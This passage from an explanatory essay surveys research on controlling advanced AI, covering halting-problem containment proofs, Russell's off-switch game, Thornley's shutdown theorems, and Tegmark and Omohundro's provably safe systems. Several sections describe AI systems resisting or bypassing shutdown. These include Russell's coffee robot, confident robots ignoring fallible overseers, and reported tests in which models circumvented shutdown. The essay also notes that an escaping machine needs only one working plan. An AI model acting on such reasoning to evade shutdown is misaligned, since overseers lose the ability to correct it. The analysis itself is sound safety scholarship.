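4. A perfect harm-checker that examined HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts on I. Since this works for every T and every I, the checker would solve the halting problem.
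5. No program can do that, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

The argument doesn't require anyone to run HaltHarm, because the checker only reads it. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine could run any program, so checking the machine would mean checking arbitrary programs. They consider this ability unavoidable in a machine general enough to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

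The proof shows that no single checker can take every possible program as input, always finish and always be right. It does not rule out a checker that meets only some of these conditions.

The proof also bears more on prediction than on containment. A guard could let HaltHarm run without predicting anything, and step in only if the program reached its harmful instruction. This would stop every harmful run and no harmless one, even though nobody could tell beforehand which runs would be harmful. The guard must recognise a harmful action when the machine attempts it, which is easy with HaltHarm because its harmful instruction is labelled. A real machine, though, might order chemicals for a purpose that nobody understands. The difficulty, as with the problems that worried Wiener, is understanding what a machine is doing in time to stop it, and the halting problem doesn't make that impossible.

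Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in the journal version than in the preprint. They claim that "total containment" is impossible, rather than "containment", and add that in the best case people will have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They also point out that people already run billions of programs without proof that these won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't settle that question.

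### Can anyone recognise a superintelligence?

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result that includes the halting problem as one case. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) states it exactly. A property of the function that a program computes (the output, if any, that it gives for each input) is decidable only if all such functions have the property or none do.

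The trick behind HaltHarm also explains why. Suppose a perfect checker could decide whether any program ever prints the word "attack". We could take any program T, hide its output, and add an instruction after it to print "attack". The combined program would print the word only if T halts, so the checker would again solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem applies only to what a program does, not to how it is written or how long it takes to run. For example, anyone can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. Alfonseca and colleagues leave out this restriction when they state the theorem, and they apply it to the property "display superintelligence". They conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

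Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, thinks this is a mistake. Fox conjectures that intelligence requires a certain speed. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent, however good its answers were. If so, two programs can compute the same function although only one is intelligent, because pointless loops can slow a program down without changing its answers. Rice's theorem then doesn't apply, and the argument that people can't recognise intelligence fails, though this wouldn't prove that they can.

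A more practical definition avoids most of the difficulty. If a superintelligence is a machine that can solve each of a thousand particular problems within a day, people can test for one by setting the problems and waiting. They still won't know how it will behave on other problems, which matters more for control.

Fox accepts the result about harm, at least if harm depends only on a machine's outputs, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume. He prefers a stricter definition of containment, under which a machine must not even write down a secret and erase it before answering, because somebody could read its memory in the meantime. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this definition, which depends on how the machine works. But a stricter requirement is unlikely to be easier to check, and Fox suspects that it is undecidable too.

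### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Many popular accounts treated the paper as a proof that safe AI is impossible, so Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in February 2021. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* argues that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers deal with particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, no method could verify every program, but researchers have verified an entire operating system.

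Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard containment is, but the example also illustrates this point. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before it halts. No general method can identify busy beavers, and even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse. The record-holding program with ten rules runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 other programs of that size seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of volunteers proved that none of them beats the record. So people can sometimes analyse every program of a given size without a method that works for all sizes. But the task soon becomes unmanageable as programs grow. A program with twelve rules that held the record for its size in 2010 runs for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps.

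CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since people could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can in principle run any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do, and CSER expects the same of an intelligent machine.

The reply is right about the logic, but it makes the practical task sound easier than it is. People have mostly verified programs that they wrote with verification in mind. A modern AI system's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, and nobody chose those numbers to make the system easy to check. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

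### What a cautious checker can approve

A checker that is allowed to reject safe programs can avoid approving any dangerous ones. Suppose a program controls the pressure in a chemical tank, and the only dangerous thing it can do is set the pressure above 90. A cautious checker could approve a program only if the program's last instruction replaces any number above 90 with 90 and no other instruction can reach the valve.

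Every program that this checker approves is safe, however complicated the rest of the program is. The checker can approve a program that includes an arbitrary program T without predicting what T will do. If T never halts, no new setting reaches the valve, and if T halts, the setting is at most 90.

A cautious checker also rejects some safe programs. It would reject one that always sets the pressure to 50 but lacks the final instruction. A better checker would approve this program, but no checker can approve every safe program without also approving some dangerous ones. A cautious checker must reject HaltHarm unless it can prove that T runs forever, and for some programs that do run forever it will find no proof. Its only mistakes are rejections of safe programs, so the "positive error rate" that Alfonseca and colleagues describe doesn't have to include any chance of releasing a harmful machine.

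Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, construct a program that such a checker can't approve, although people can see that it is fine. Their checker decides whether programs always halt, and may answer "don't know". It is accurate if its definite answers are never wrong, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. In the simplest version, the program runs the checker on its own code. The program loops forever if the checker answers "always halts", and stops at once if the checker gives any other answer.

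An accurate checker can't answer that this program halts, because the program would then run forever. It must give a different answer, which makes the program halt. Anyone who trusts the checker can follow this reasoning and be sure that the program halts, but the checker can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once.

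This result is less serious than it sounds, because the paper's definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding. A system must have some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a proof. It could outdo everyone in medicine, physics and chess and still not meet the definition because of this one puzzle. The human proof also depends on trusting the checker, since people who weren't sure it was accurate couldn't be sure that the program halts. The loss for overseers is small. Their checker will reject some harmless programs, and they can approve a few of those themselves.

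### Machines designed to halt

A time limit removes undecidability. Suppose the tank's controller reads a whole-number level from 0 to 100, and the hardware cuts it off after 1,000 steps. A checker can run the controller on all 101 levels in at most 101,000 steps, which covers everything the controller can do.

The number of cases grows very quickly with the controller's memory. If 20 bits of memory carry over from one reading to the next, there are 101 × 2<sup>20</sup> cases, or about 106 million, which a computer can still check easily. With 300 bits, enough to store fewer than 40 letters of text, there are about 2 × 10<sup>92</sup> cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could check every case for a system that stores even a paragraph, so the checker needs a proof that covers many cases at once, as it had with the instruction that limits the pressure.

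Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 building AI only from finite machines that are sure to halt. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that an exhaustive search can check any particular finite machine, but objects that the search may take too long. He compares it to chess, where perfect play exists in principle because the game is finite, but no computer could examine all of the roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions. This is a good objection to relying on exhaustive search, but it doesn't show that every useful safety property is too hard to check. Gumbau Mezquita himself says that only the worst cases have to be too hard.

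He also objects that no program can certify safety across all possible finite machines, which follows from a theorem that the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But somebody who wants to run one machine needs a certificate only for that machine. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI that can modify itself might become any of the others, so the certificate would have to cover them too. That depends on whether people let the machine change itself before checking the new version.

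He also shows that any finite set of tests leaves some inputs untried, so a program can pass every test and misbehave on all other inputs. This result applies to checkers that look only at a program's behaviour. A checker that reads the code can do better. The tank checker, for example, covers every possible input by looking at the last instruction.

### Yampolskiy's case against control

Roman Yampolskiy goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues by trying to show that control is impossible in all four senses he distinguished with his self-driving car example. In the first version of his paper, from July 2020, he concluded that people can hope for safer AI but never for 100% safe AI, and that anything less than 100% isn't enough when human survival is at stake.

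Yampolskiy's starting point is that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they put resources into it, and that AI safety research has skipped this step. It is reasonable to ask the people who want to build a superintelligence to show that they can control it, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that control is impossible. The longer version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), deliberately concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that a solution for this case would also work for easier ones. That may be so, but a proof that the hardest case is impossible would tell us nothing about easier ones. He accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is "fully controllable", and the systems that matter lie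 somewhere between that program and his worst case.

He then considers each kind of control in turn. He uses the paradoxical order "Disobey!" to argue against explicit control, or literal obedience. But a machine could respond with an error message, as a calculator does when asked to divide by zero. People lose nothing if the machine fails to carry out the order, because it describes no outcome that anybody could want. The order "Stop!" contains no such paradox.

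Yampolskiy argues against delegated control, under which the machine decides what is good for people, by considering a proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown wiser together. Yampolskiy replies that a machine serving this imagined humanity might override real people, and might even decide that they would be better off if they had never existed. This is a fair objection to a machine that people can't overrule. But he also claims that any superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values "would not be very useful". An accountant can share a client's aim of paying less tax and still be useful, because the accountant knows the tax rules.

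He offers no separate proof against implicit or aligned control, where the machine uses common sense about what people mean. He treats them as compromises between the two extremes and concludes that neither can guarantee both safety and control. That doesn't follow from the failure of the extremes, because a compromise may avoid the problems of both. He may still be right that there is no guarantee. But he also says that a system at a suitable point between the extremes could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk", which is very different from saying that people can't control AI.

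Yampolskiy supports his case with impossibility results from many other fields, and says that a solution to the control problem would imply that several of them are wrong. One of his examples, from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, shows why this is too strong. A regulator that reacts to errors can't be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing left to react to. A thermostat is imperfect in this way, since it lets the room cool slightly before it turns on the heating, but it still controls the temperature well enough to satisfy most people.

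### Safety that lasts

Yampolskiy's comparison of permanent safety to perpetual motion is a stronger argument, because it concerns systems that keep changing. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he said that people can "keep up for a while" but not indefinitely. He argued that defenders have to protect everything, whereas an attacker needs to find only one weakness. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes another of his remarks from that year, that AI is not "static software". It keeps learning and rewriting its code, so people would need a guarantee that each new version is as safe as the last.

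Perpetual motion would violate the laws of physics, but no known law requires a program to become less safe each time somebody rewrites it. If the controller of the chemical tank can rewrite all its instructions except the last one, the pressure limit will still hold after a trillion rewrites, and one proof covers them all. This also weakens the premise about bug-free software in *Why They Disagree*'s reconstruction of Yampolskiy's argument, because only the part that enforces the limit has to be free of bugs, and that part can be small.

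The example works because the program cannot change the last instruction and because "at most 90" is easy to define. A superintelligence might persuade an engineer to remove the limit or find another way to affect the tank, and the proof would not cover either case. "Harm nobody" is also much harder to define than a maximum pressure. Yampolskiy's argument about the single weakness is convincing here, but it concerns clever opponents and unclear goals and has little to do with perpetual motion.

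Gumbau Mezquita tries to turn the worry about self-modification into a theorem. He imagines a fixed rule that changes each version of a program into the next. He shows that, for certain rules, no program can decide for every version whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. He concludes that even when people know the present version is safe, no program can determine whether the next one will be.

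His own example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule always produces a successor that answers at most one input, so every successor is unsafe. Someone who knows that the present version is safe can always correctly predict that the next one won't be. Nobody can decide in general whether the present version is safe, but Rice's theorem had already established that.

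The conclusion is true for some other rules. If each version prints the text of its successor, for instance, the successor could be any program. People can deal with this by keeping the old version running until they have proved that the new one is safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards the delay as a real sacrifice, and Vinge's point about competition applies, since a rival who doesn't wait will have the better machine sooner.

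He also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't solve the problem. A supervisor able to check a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This argument assumes that a checker must be about as capable as the thing it checks. But the tank's checker is much simpler than the programs it approves, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Tegmark later based a proposal for controlling AI on that difference.

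### The same limits bind the machine

A superintelligence couldn't solve the halting problem either. Fox bases this on a version of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, under which no physical device, and so no AI, can compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory. The principle is unproved but widely accepted. If it is right, greater intelligence may make some calculations much faster but won't make an undecidable question decidable.

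An AI trying to build a more capable successor would therefore have its own control problem, because it would have no general method for checking whether any possible successor shared its goals. Yampolskiy finds this difficulty in the work of the economist Joshua Gans. A cautious AI might delay an intelligence explosion. It could also build only successors that it could prove safe for its own purposes, as people can.

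The same limits apply to both sides, but they may cause more trouble for the overseers. Overseers who want a guarantee have to rule out every harmful thing the machine might do. A machine trying to escape needs only one plan that works, and it doesn't have to solve the halting problem to find one.

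## 2016 to 2019: Russell's proposal for machines that are unsure what people want

Containment would matter much less if a machine had no reason to escape. Stuart Russell, one of the four scientists who wrote the 2014 article, proposed a way to remove that reason. In 2016 he and three colleagues published a mathematical model of a machine that does better by leaving its off-switch alone. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he made the broader argument that researchers had built AI on a mistaken plan from the start.

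### King Midas and the gorillas

Russell calls that plan the standard model. People give a machine a fixed objective, such as winning a game of chess, and the machine works out how to achieve it. He thinks this becomes dangerous with powerful machines, because they may achieve exactly what people asked for. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. In one of Russell's modern versions, a machine told to make the oceans less acidic suffocates humanity in the process.

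A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to resist correction. Russell's slogan is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it does better by stopping them, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Russell thus explains what would lead a machine to defeat its restraints, which the 2014 article never did.

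Wiener had advised people to make sure they gave a machine the purpose they really wanted. Russell thinks nobody can do that for a powerful machine acting in the real world, because nobody can write down everything people care about.

Russell describes the stakes as the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only as far as people let them. He asks whether people could keep their power and independence alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves. The comparison fairly shows how vulnerable the less intelligent side can be. But people design their machines, a control gorillas never had over human minds, and Russell's proposal depends on that difference.

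The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in The New York Times that a machine with general intelligence would have common sense and values, so it wouldn't suffocate anyone to fix the oceans. She has a point about understanding, since systems trained on human writing usually grasp much of what a request leaves unsaid. But a machine, like a swindler who understands his victims, can know what people want and still not act on it.

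### Three principles

Russell offers three principles to people who design AI. He doesn't mean them as rules to write into the machine's code.

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

"Preferences" here covers everything people might care about, however far in the future. A machine that sees someone fill the kettle every morning can infer that they probably like hot drinks. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to the objective behind it. They use the term "assistance game" for the whole arrangement, in which a machine helps a person without knowing exactly what the person wants.

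A machine built on Russell's principles would take a person's attempt to switch it off as a sign that the person had noticed something wrong, whereas a machine with a fixed objective would treat the attempt as an obstacle. Because Russell's machine is trying to do what the person wants, it has a reason to allow the shutdown. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, who wanted to get out of the house, it would rather wait for the people in charge to decide. The argument is attractive as an answer to the question of 2014 because it doesn't require the person to be stronger or cleverer than the machine.

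### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues, one of them Russell, expressed this reasoning mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how good it would be for a person. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off-switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the person its plan and letting them allow it or switch the robot off.

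Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring is better, even though the robot thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person judges perfectly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage is the expected benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off (here 8) or the expected harm it would risk by acting at once (here 4), whichever is smaller.

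The result depends on the person's decision being related to the value of the action. If lightning were as likely to disable the robot during a good action as during a bad one, the robot would learn nothing about its action from being struck, and would do better to protect itself with a lightning rod.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, they allow the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

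0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only when e is below one third. A robot that expects the person to be wrong more than a third of the time will act without asking.

### A machine that knows people well

A robot that watches people for long enough should become more confident about what they want. If the payoffs stay the same, a more confident robot tolerates less human error.

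| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot won't defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a robot completely certain of what a person wants will defer to that person only if the person never makes a mistake. So as the robot gets better at its job, it loses the uncertainty that makes it obedient.

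This isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can make the trip without help and the toddler has no idea how to, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch. But a very capable machine might rate all adults' judgement as low as we rate the toddler's. The proof for a person who judges perfectly doesn't depend on how intelligent the robot is, but when the person's judgement is imperfect, it matters a great deal how it compares with the robot's.

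If the robot's confidence is justified, ignoring the person produces better results on average. But a robot with unjustified confidence will also ignore the person, and the off-switch is mainly meant for stopping that kind of robot.

In the 99% case, nearly all the loss from human error comes from stopping good actions, because bad ones are so rare. Someone who never allowed a bad action but stopped one good action in 40 would be too unreliable for the robot to defer to, since deferring would be worth only 9.65. A confident robot therefore has a strong reason to bypass an overseer who stops anything that looks odd.

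Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mostly in unimportant cases, and still find that a confident robot may stop deferring. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), covers any pattern of beliefs and human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what people want can't propose anything useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from the off-switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide for itself.

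However, observation alone may never make a machine certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there is a limit to what a machine can infer from an action that suits two goals. Suppose a restaurant has four dishes, one of them vegetarian, and a waiter thinks a guest is equally likely to be a vegetarian or someone who eats anything. If the guest orders the vegetarian dish, the waiter can raise the probability that the guest is a vegetarian to 80%, but not to 100%, because people who eat anything sometimes order it too. The remaining doubt gives a machine some reason to ask, though the table shows that a small doubt outweighs only a little human error.

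### Mistakes the machine doesn't know about

Russell's machine is unsure about people's preferences, but it may be sure of other things that are false. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a single programming error could make it ignore an order to shut down. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for the kind of assistance game behind the off-switch model.)

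In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 in some situations and −50 in others, with equal probability, and only the person knows which situation applies. One machine in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus, so it calculates the −50 as +54. This machine prefers the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it is uncertain about which situation it is in but not about the formula.

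The faulty machine meets the bad situation in 5% of all cases, and the loss of 50 lowers the average result by 2.5. That outweighs the gain in the other 95%, where the person can get at most 2. An off-switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help, because it calculates that continuing is worth far more than stopping.

If the programmers instead force the machine to stop when told, the person can order the safe action first and a shutdown if the machine disobeys. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a course of action in which the off-switch doesn't work, it will take it. Carey also considered giving the machine the same score on its own objective for shutting down as it would have got by continuing. The machine then avoids the switch if that would raise its score even slightly, and accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would lower it.

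In his book, published two years later, Russell says the machine should give at least a small probability to every logically possible human preference. In principle, it could then discover almost any mistake about what people want. Carey had already argued that no machine could do all the necessary calculations, so programmers would need shortcuts, and those shortcuts could contain errors.

Carey wanted to add a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that would work even if the rest of the machine was badly wrong. He thought this "quite feasible" within Russell's framework. The module resembles the last instruction in the chemical tank's controller, which limits the pressure whatever the other instructions do. Carey also required that the machine have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, which is harder to achieve.

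### Listening without obeying

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts for the sake of argument that the machine's code is correct, and still finds no guarantee that it will let itself be switched off. He begins with an example from Russell's book. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Alice will say yes 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average.

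Neth then makes Rob more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so Rob does better to book without asking if Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants more than about 1.2% of the time. She might misspeak, lie or deceive herself about what she likes, and a machine that understood people would know this.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said that deferring to Alice is like gathering free information, which never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off on average. Neth objects that when Rob defers, he also has to do what Alice says. Rob would always be willing to hear her answer if he could ignore it afterwards, but an off-switch requires him to obey it.

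Some machines might even avoid learning what people want. A machine that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because evidence can mislead. A machine that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly may also avoid evidence, and no real machine can be sure of completing the computation that perfect updating requires.

Neth accepts that ignoring Alice looks reasonable if her answers are unreliable and Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But Russell made the machine uncertain because nobody knows how to write down the right objective, and writing down the right initial beliefs about human preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth also argues that even if machines defer in almost every case, one exception could be irreversible. The paper borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

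High stakes can also favour deference. In the 99% case from the table, suppose the bad outcome is worth −2,000 instead of −20. Acting at once is then worth −10.1, so the robot won't do it, and it will defer unless the person is wrong at least about a third of the time. A machine that gives disasters a large negative value can therefore be very confident and still ask. But it must first recognise that the orange sky might be a disaster, which depends on the initial beliefs that worry Neth. His argument refutes the claim that deference is guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how often a well-designed machine would fail to defer.

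### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked whether the trouble extends beyond Russell's design. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) considers how to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved three theorems that show why this is difficult. They all assume conditions that look harmless, such as that the machine's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.

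The first theorem is that a machine with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the pressing accordingly. The second suggests that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third is that a machine patient enough to be useful will give something up now to influence the button later, and will give up more the more patient it is. The third theorem is the most troubling for developers, because patience is valuable in a machine that has to carry out long projects.

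In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems show less about catastrophes than they seem to. He compares the machine to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement but prefers to obey once he tells it to drop it. Likewise, a machine might prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop. As in the off-switch game, their request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and a machine that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to defy them.

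That second reason can change the result. If the 99% robot faces a person who is wrong 10% of the time, acting at once beats deferring by 0.81. But if people's dislike of being bypassed outweighs that difference, a robot that counts this dislike among their preferences will defer. Thorstad's reply works best, though, for a machine that has already received the request, because one that expects a mistaken request might act beforehand to prevent anyone from making it.

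Thornley (2025) tries to get around the theorems by designing machines that lack a preference about when they shut down. Such a machine compares two possible futures only if they are equally long. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents on this principle to collect coins on a small grid, and the agents did nearly as well as possible by the researchers' measures. Thorstad objects that those measures miss a drawback. When an agent trained this way can prolong the game, it chooses at random whether to do so, even if a longer game would let it collect many more coins. A household robot with the same lack of preference might not recharge its battery, although its owner could do that for it.

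*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two lines of work by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. It requires that the machine always have a better option than blocking a shutdown instruction. "Non-Archimedean" utilities are scales of value on which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. If such a scale ranked obedience above everything else, no gain could make disobedience the better choice, but the toddler could then stop the car on a motorway.

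### Has anyone built one?

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the method to the block-building video game Minecraft, where an AI assistant helps a person build a structure without knowing beforehand what it should look like. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and what will count as success, and a search program uses these predictions to plan while the goal is still uncertain. The result shows that the approach can work in a fairly complex setting, but the experiment tested only whether the assistant was helpful, not whether a machine more capable than its user would leave an off-switch alone.

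No company appears to have trained a large language model in this way. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare or rate a model's answers and trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. This partly follows Russell's third principle, because the model learns from human behaviour, but it doesn't make the model keep track of how uncertain it is about the user's goal. Neth also notes that nothing in the design of today's models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. So even a model trained through assistance games might not behave like the ideal robot in the proofs.

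Ordinary models have sometimes resisted being shut down in tests. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to continue in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

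Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply, which suggests that confusion about the instructions had caused much of it. The experiment is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do, because the models are no longer the most capable and the task was a maths exercise with no catastrophe involved. But it shows that a model can disregard an off-switch during a harmless task, much as Russell's coffee robot would.

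### Russell's regret about "alignment"

In October 2026 Russell commented on OpenAI's decision to scrap a model, planned for release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. His argument was different from Yampolskiy's, although the headline makes the two sound close.

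InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that Russell first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. He thinks the term has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a machine once and then leave it to run by itself.

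Russell was repeating the case he had made in *Human Compatible*. According to InternetUA, he said that fixed objectives worked well enough in laboratories, where a robot could do little more than drive to the lift and greet a visitor, and people could foresee most of the consequences. They fail when a powerful system acts in the wider world, where a badly stated wish can do as much damage as Midas's. His three principles therefore assume that nobody can specify the right goals completely and in advance, and are meant to keep the machine correctable anyway.

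He also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow the development of AI, and called instead on governments to certify models before companies release them. He compared this to the rules for aircraft, which can't carry passengers until they have passed long tests and received a safety certificate. Aircraft designers have to show that a crash is very unlikely, though not that it is impossible. Nobody yet knows how to show that a machine more capable than its examiners is that safe.

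## 2023 to 2024: Tegmark's proposal to allow only systems proved safe

Examiners may be unable to judge a machine more capable than themselves, but they could still judge its evidence if it were easy to check. Max Tegmark, another of the four scientists who wrote the 2014 article, based a proposal on this idea with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that people should run powerful AI only if it carries a mathematical proof that it meets their requirements. They called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people.

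### What no machine can do

Tegmark and Omohundro want to restrain machines with facts about what is impossible. However intelligent a system becomes, they write, it can't prove a falsehood or "do what is provably impossible". For example, nobody can beat a noughts and crosses player who makes no mistakes. All the correct replies fit in a small booklet, so a child who followed it would never lose to a superintelligence.

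The 2014 article considered limits only as possible ceilings on what AI could achieve, and the halting problem limits what people can check about an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to use limits to prevent harm, by designing a computer or laboratory machine so that the rules it works by make the harmful action impossible, and proving this before switching it on.

The superintelligence could still win by bribing the child or drawing a fourth row on the board. The theorem covers only play within the rules, so the proposal depends on how much of the world people can describe as exactly as a game.

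Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that there is no other path on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so they argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough machine may find that way. This is right for a complete description of a finite machine. But the proof may be far too long for anyone to write down, so a system may be safe even if nobody has found a proof. The argument therefore shows that a proof is needed to guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that one is needed for good odds of safety.

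### Finding a proof and checking one

The scheme extends "proof-carrying code", which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. It works like this:

1. A powerful AI, probably a neural network, learns how to do some job.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, an exact statement of what the finished tool must and must not do.
3. The AI writes an ordinary program for the job, along with a proof that the program meets the specification.
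4. A small checker, which people wrote themselves, goes through the proof line by line.
5. The computer runs the program only if the proof is valid.

People could use the AI's programs without understanding them or trusting the AI, because the checker will reject any false proof that a dishonest AI submits. Good, by contrast, relied on the AI being docile. The procedure doesn't conflict with the containment proof, because the checker is allowed to refuse any program that lacks a valid proof.

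All this works only if checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes some trial and error, but checking that 89 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. The same is true of formal proofs, which are strings of symbols in which every line must follow from earlier lines by fixed rules. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10<sup>1,699</sup> strings of 1,000 symbols, far too many to search blindly, but a checker has to read only the one it is given. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, that has only 300 lines of code and takes time in proportion to the proof's length. A person can inspect that much code, so the checker doesn't need a cleverer supervisor of its own, as Gumbau Mezquita feared it would.

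Breaking a problem into parts makes a proof easier to find. If finding a proof of length n takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, a proof of length 100 takes about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, while two proofs of length 50 take about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> in total. An AI that is good at identifying useful intermediate results can therefore find proofs that a blind search would take too long to reach.

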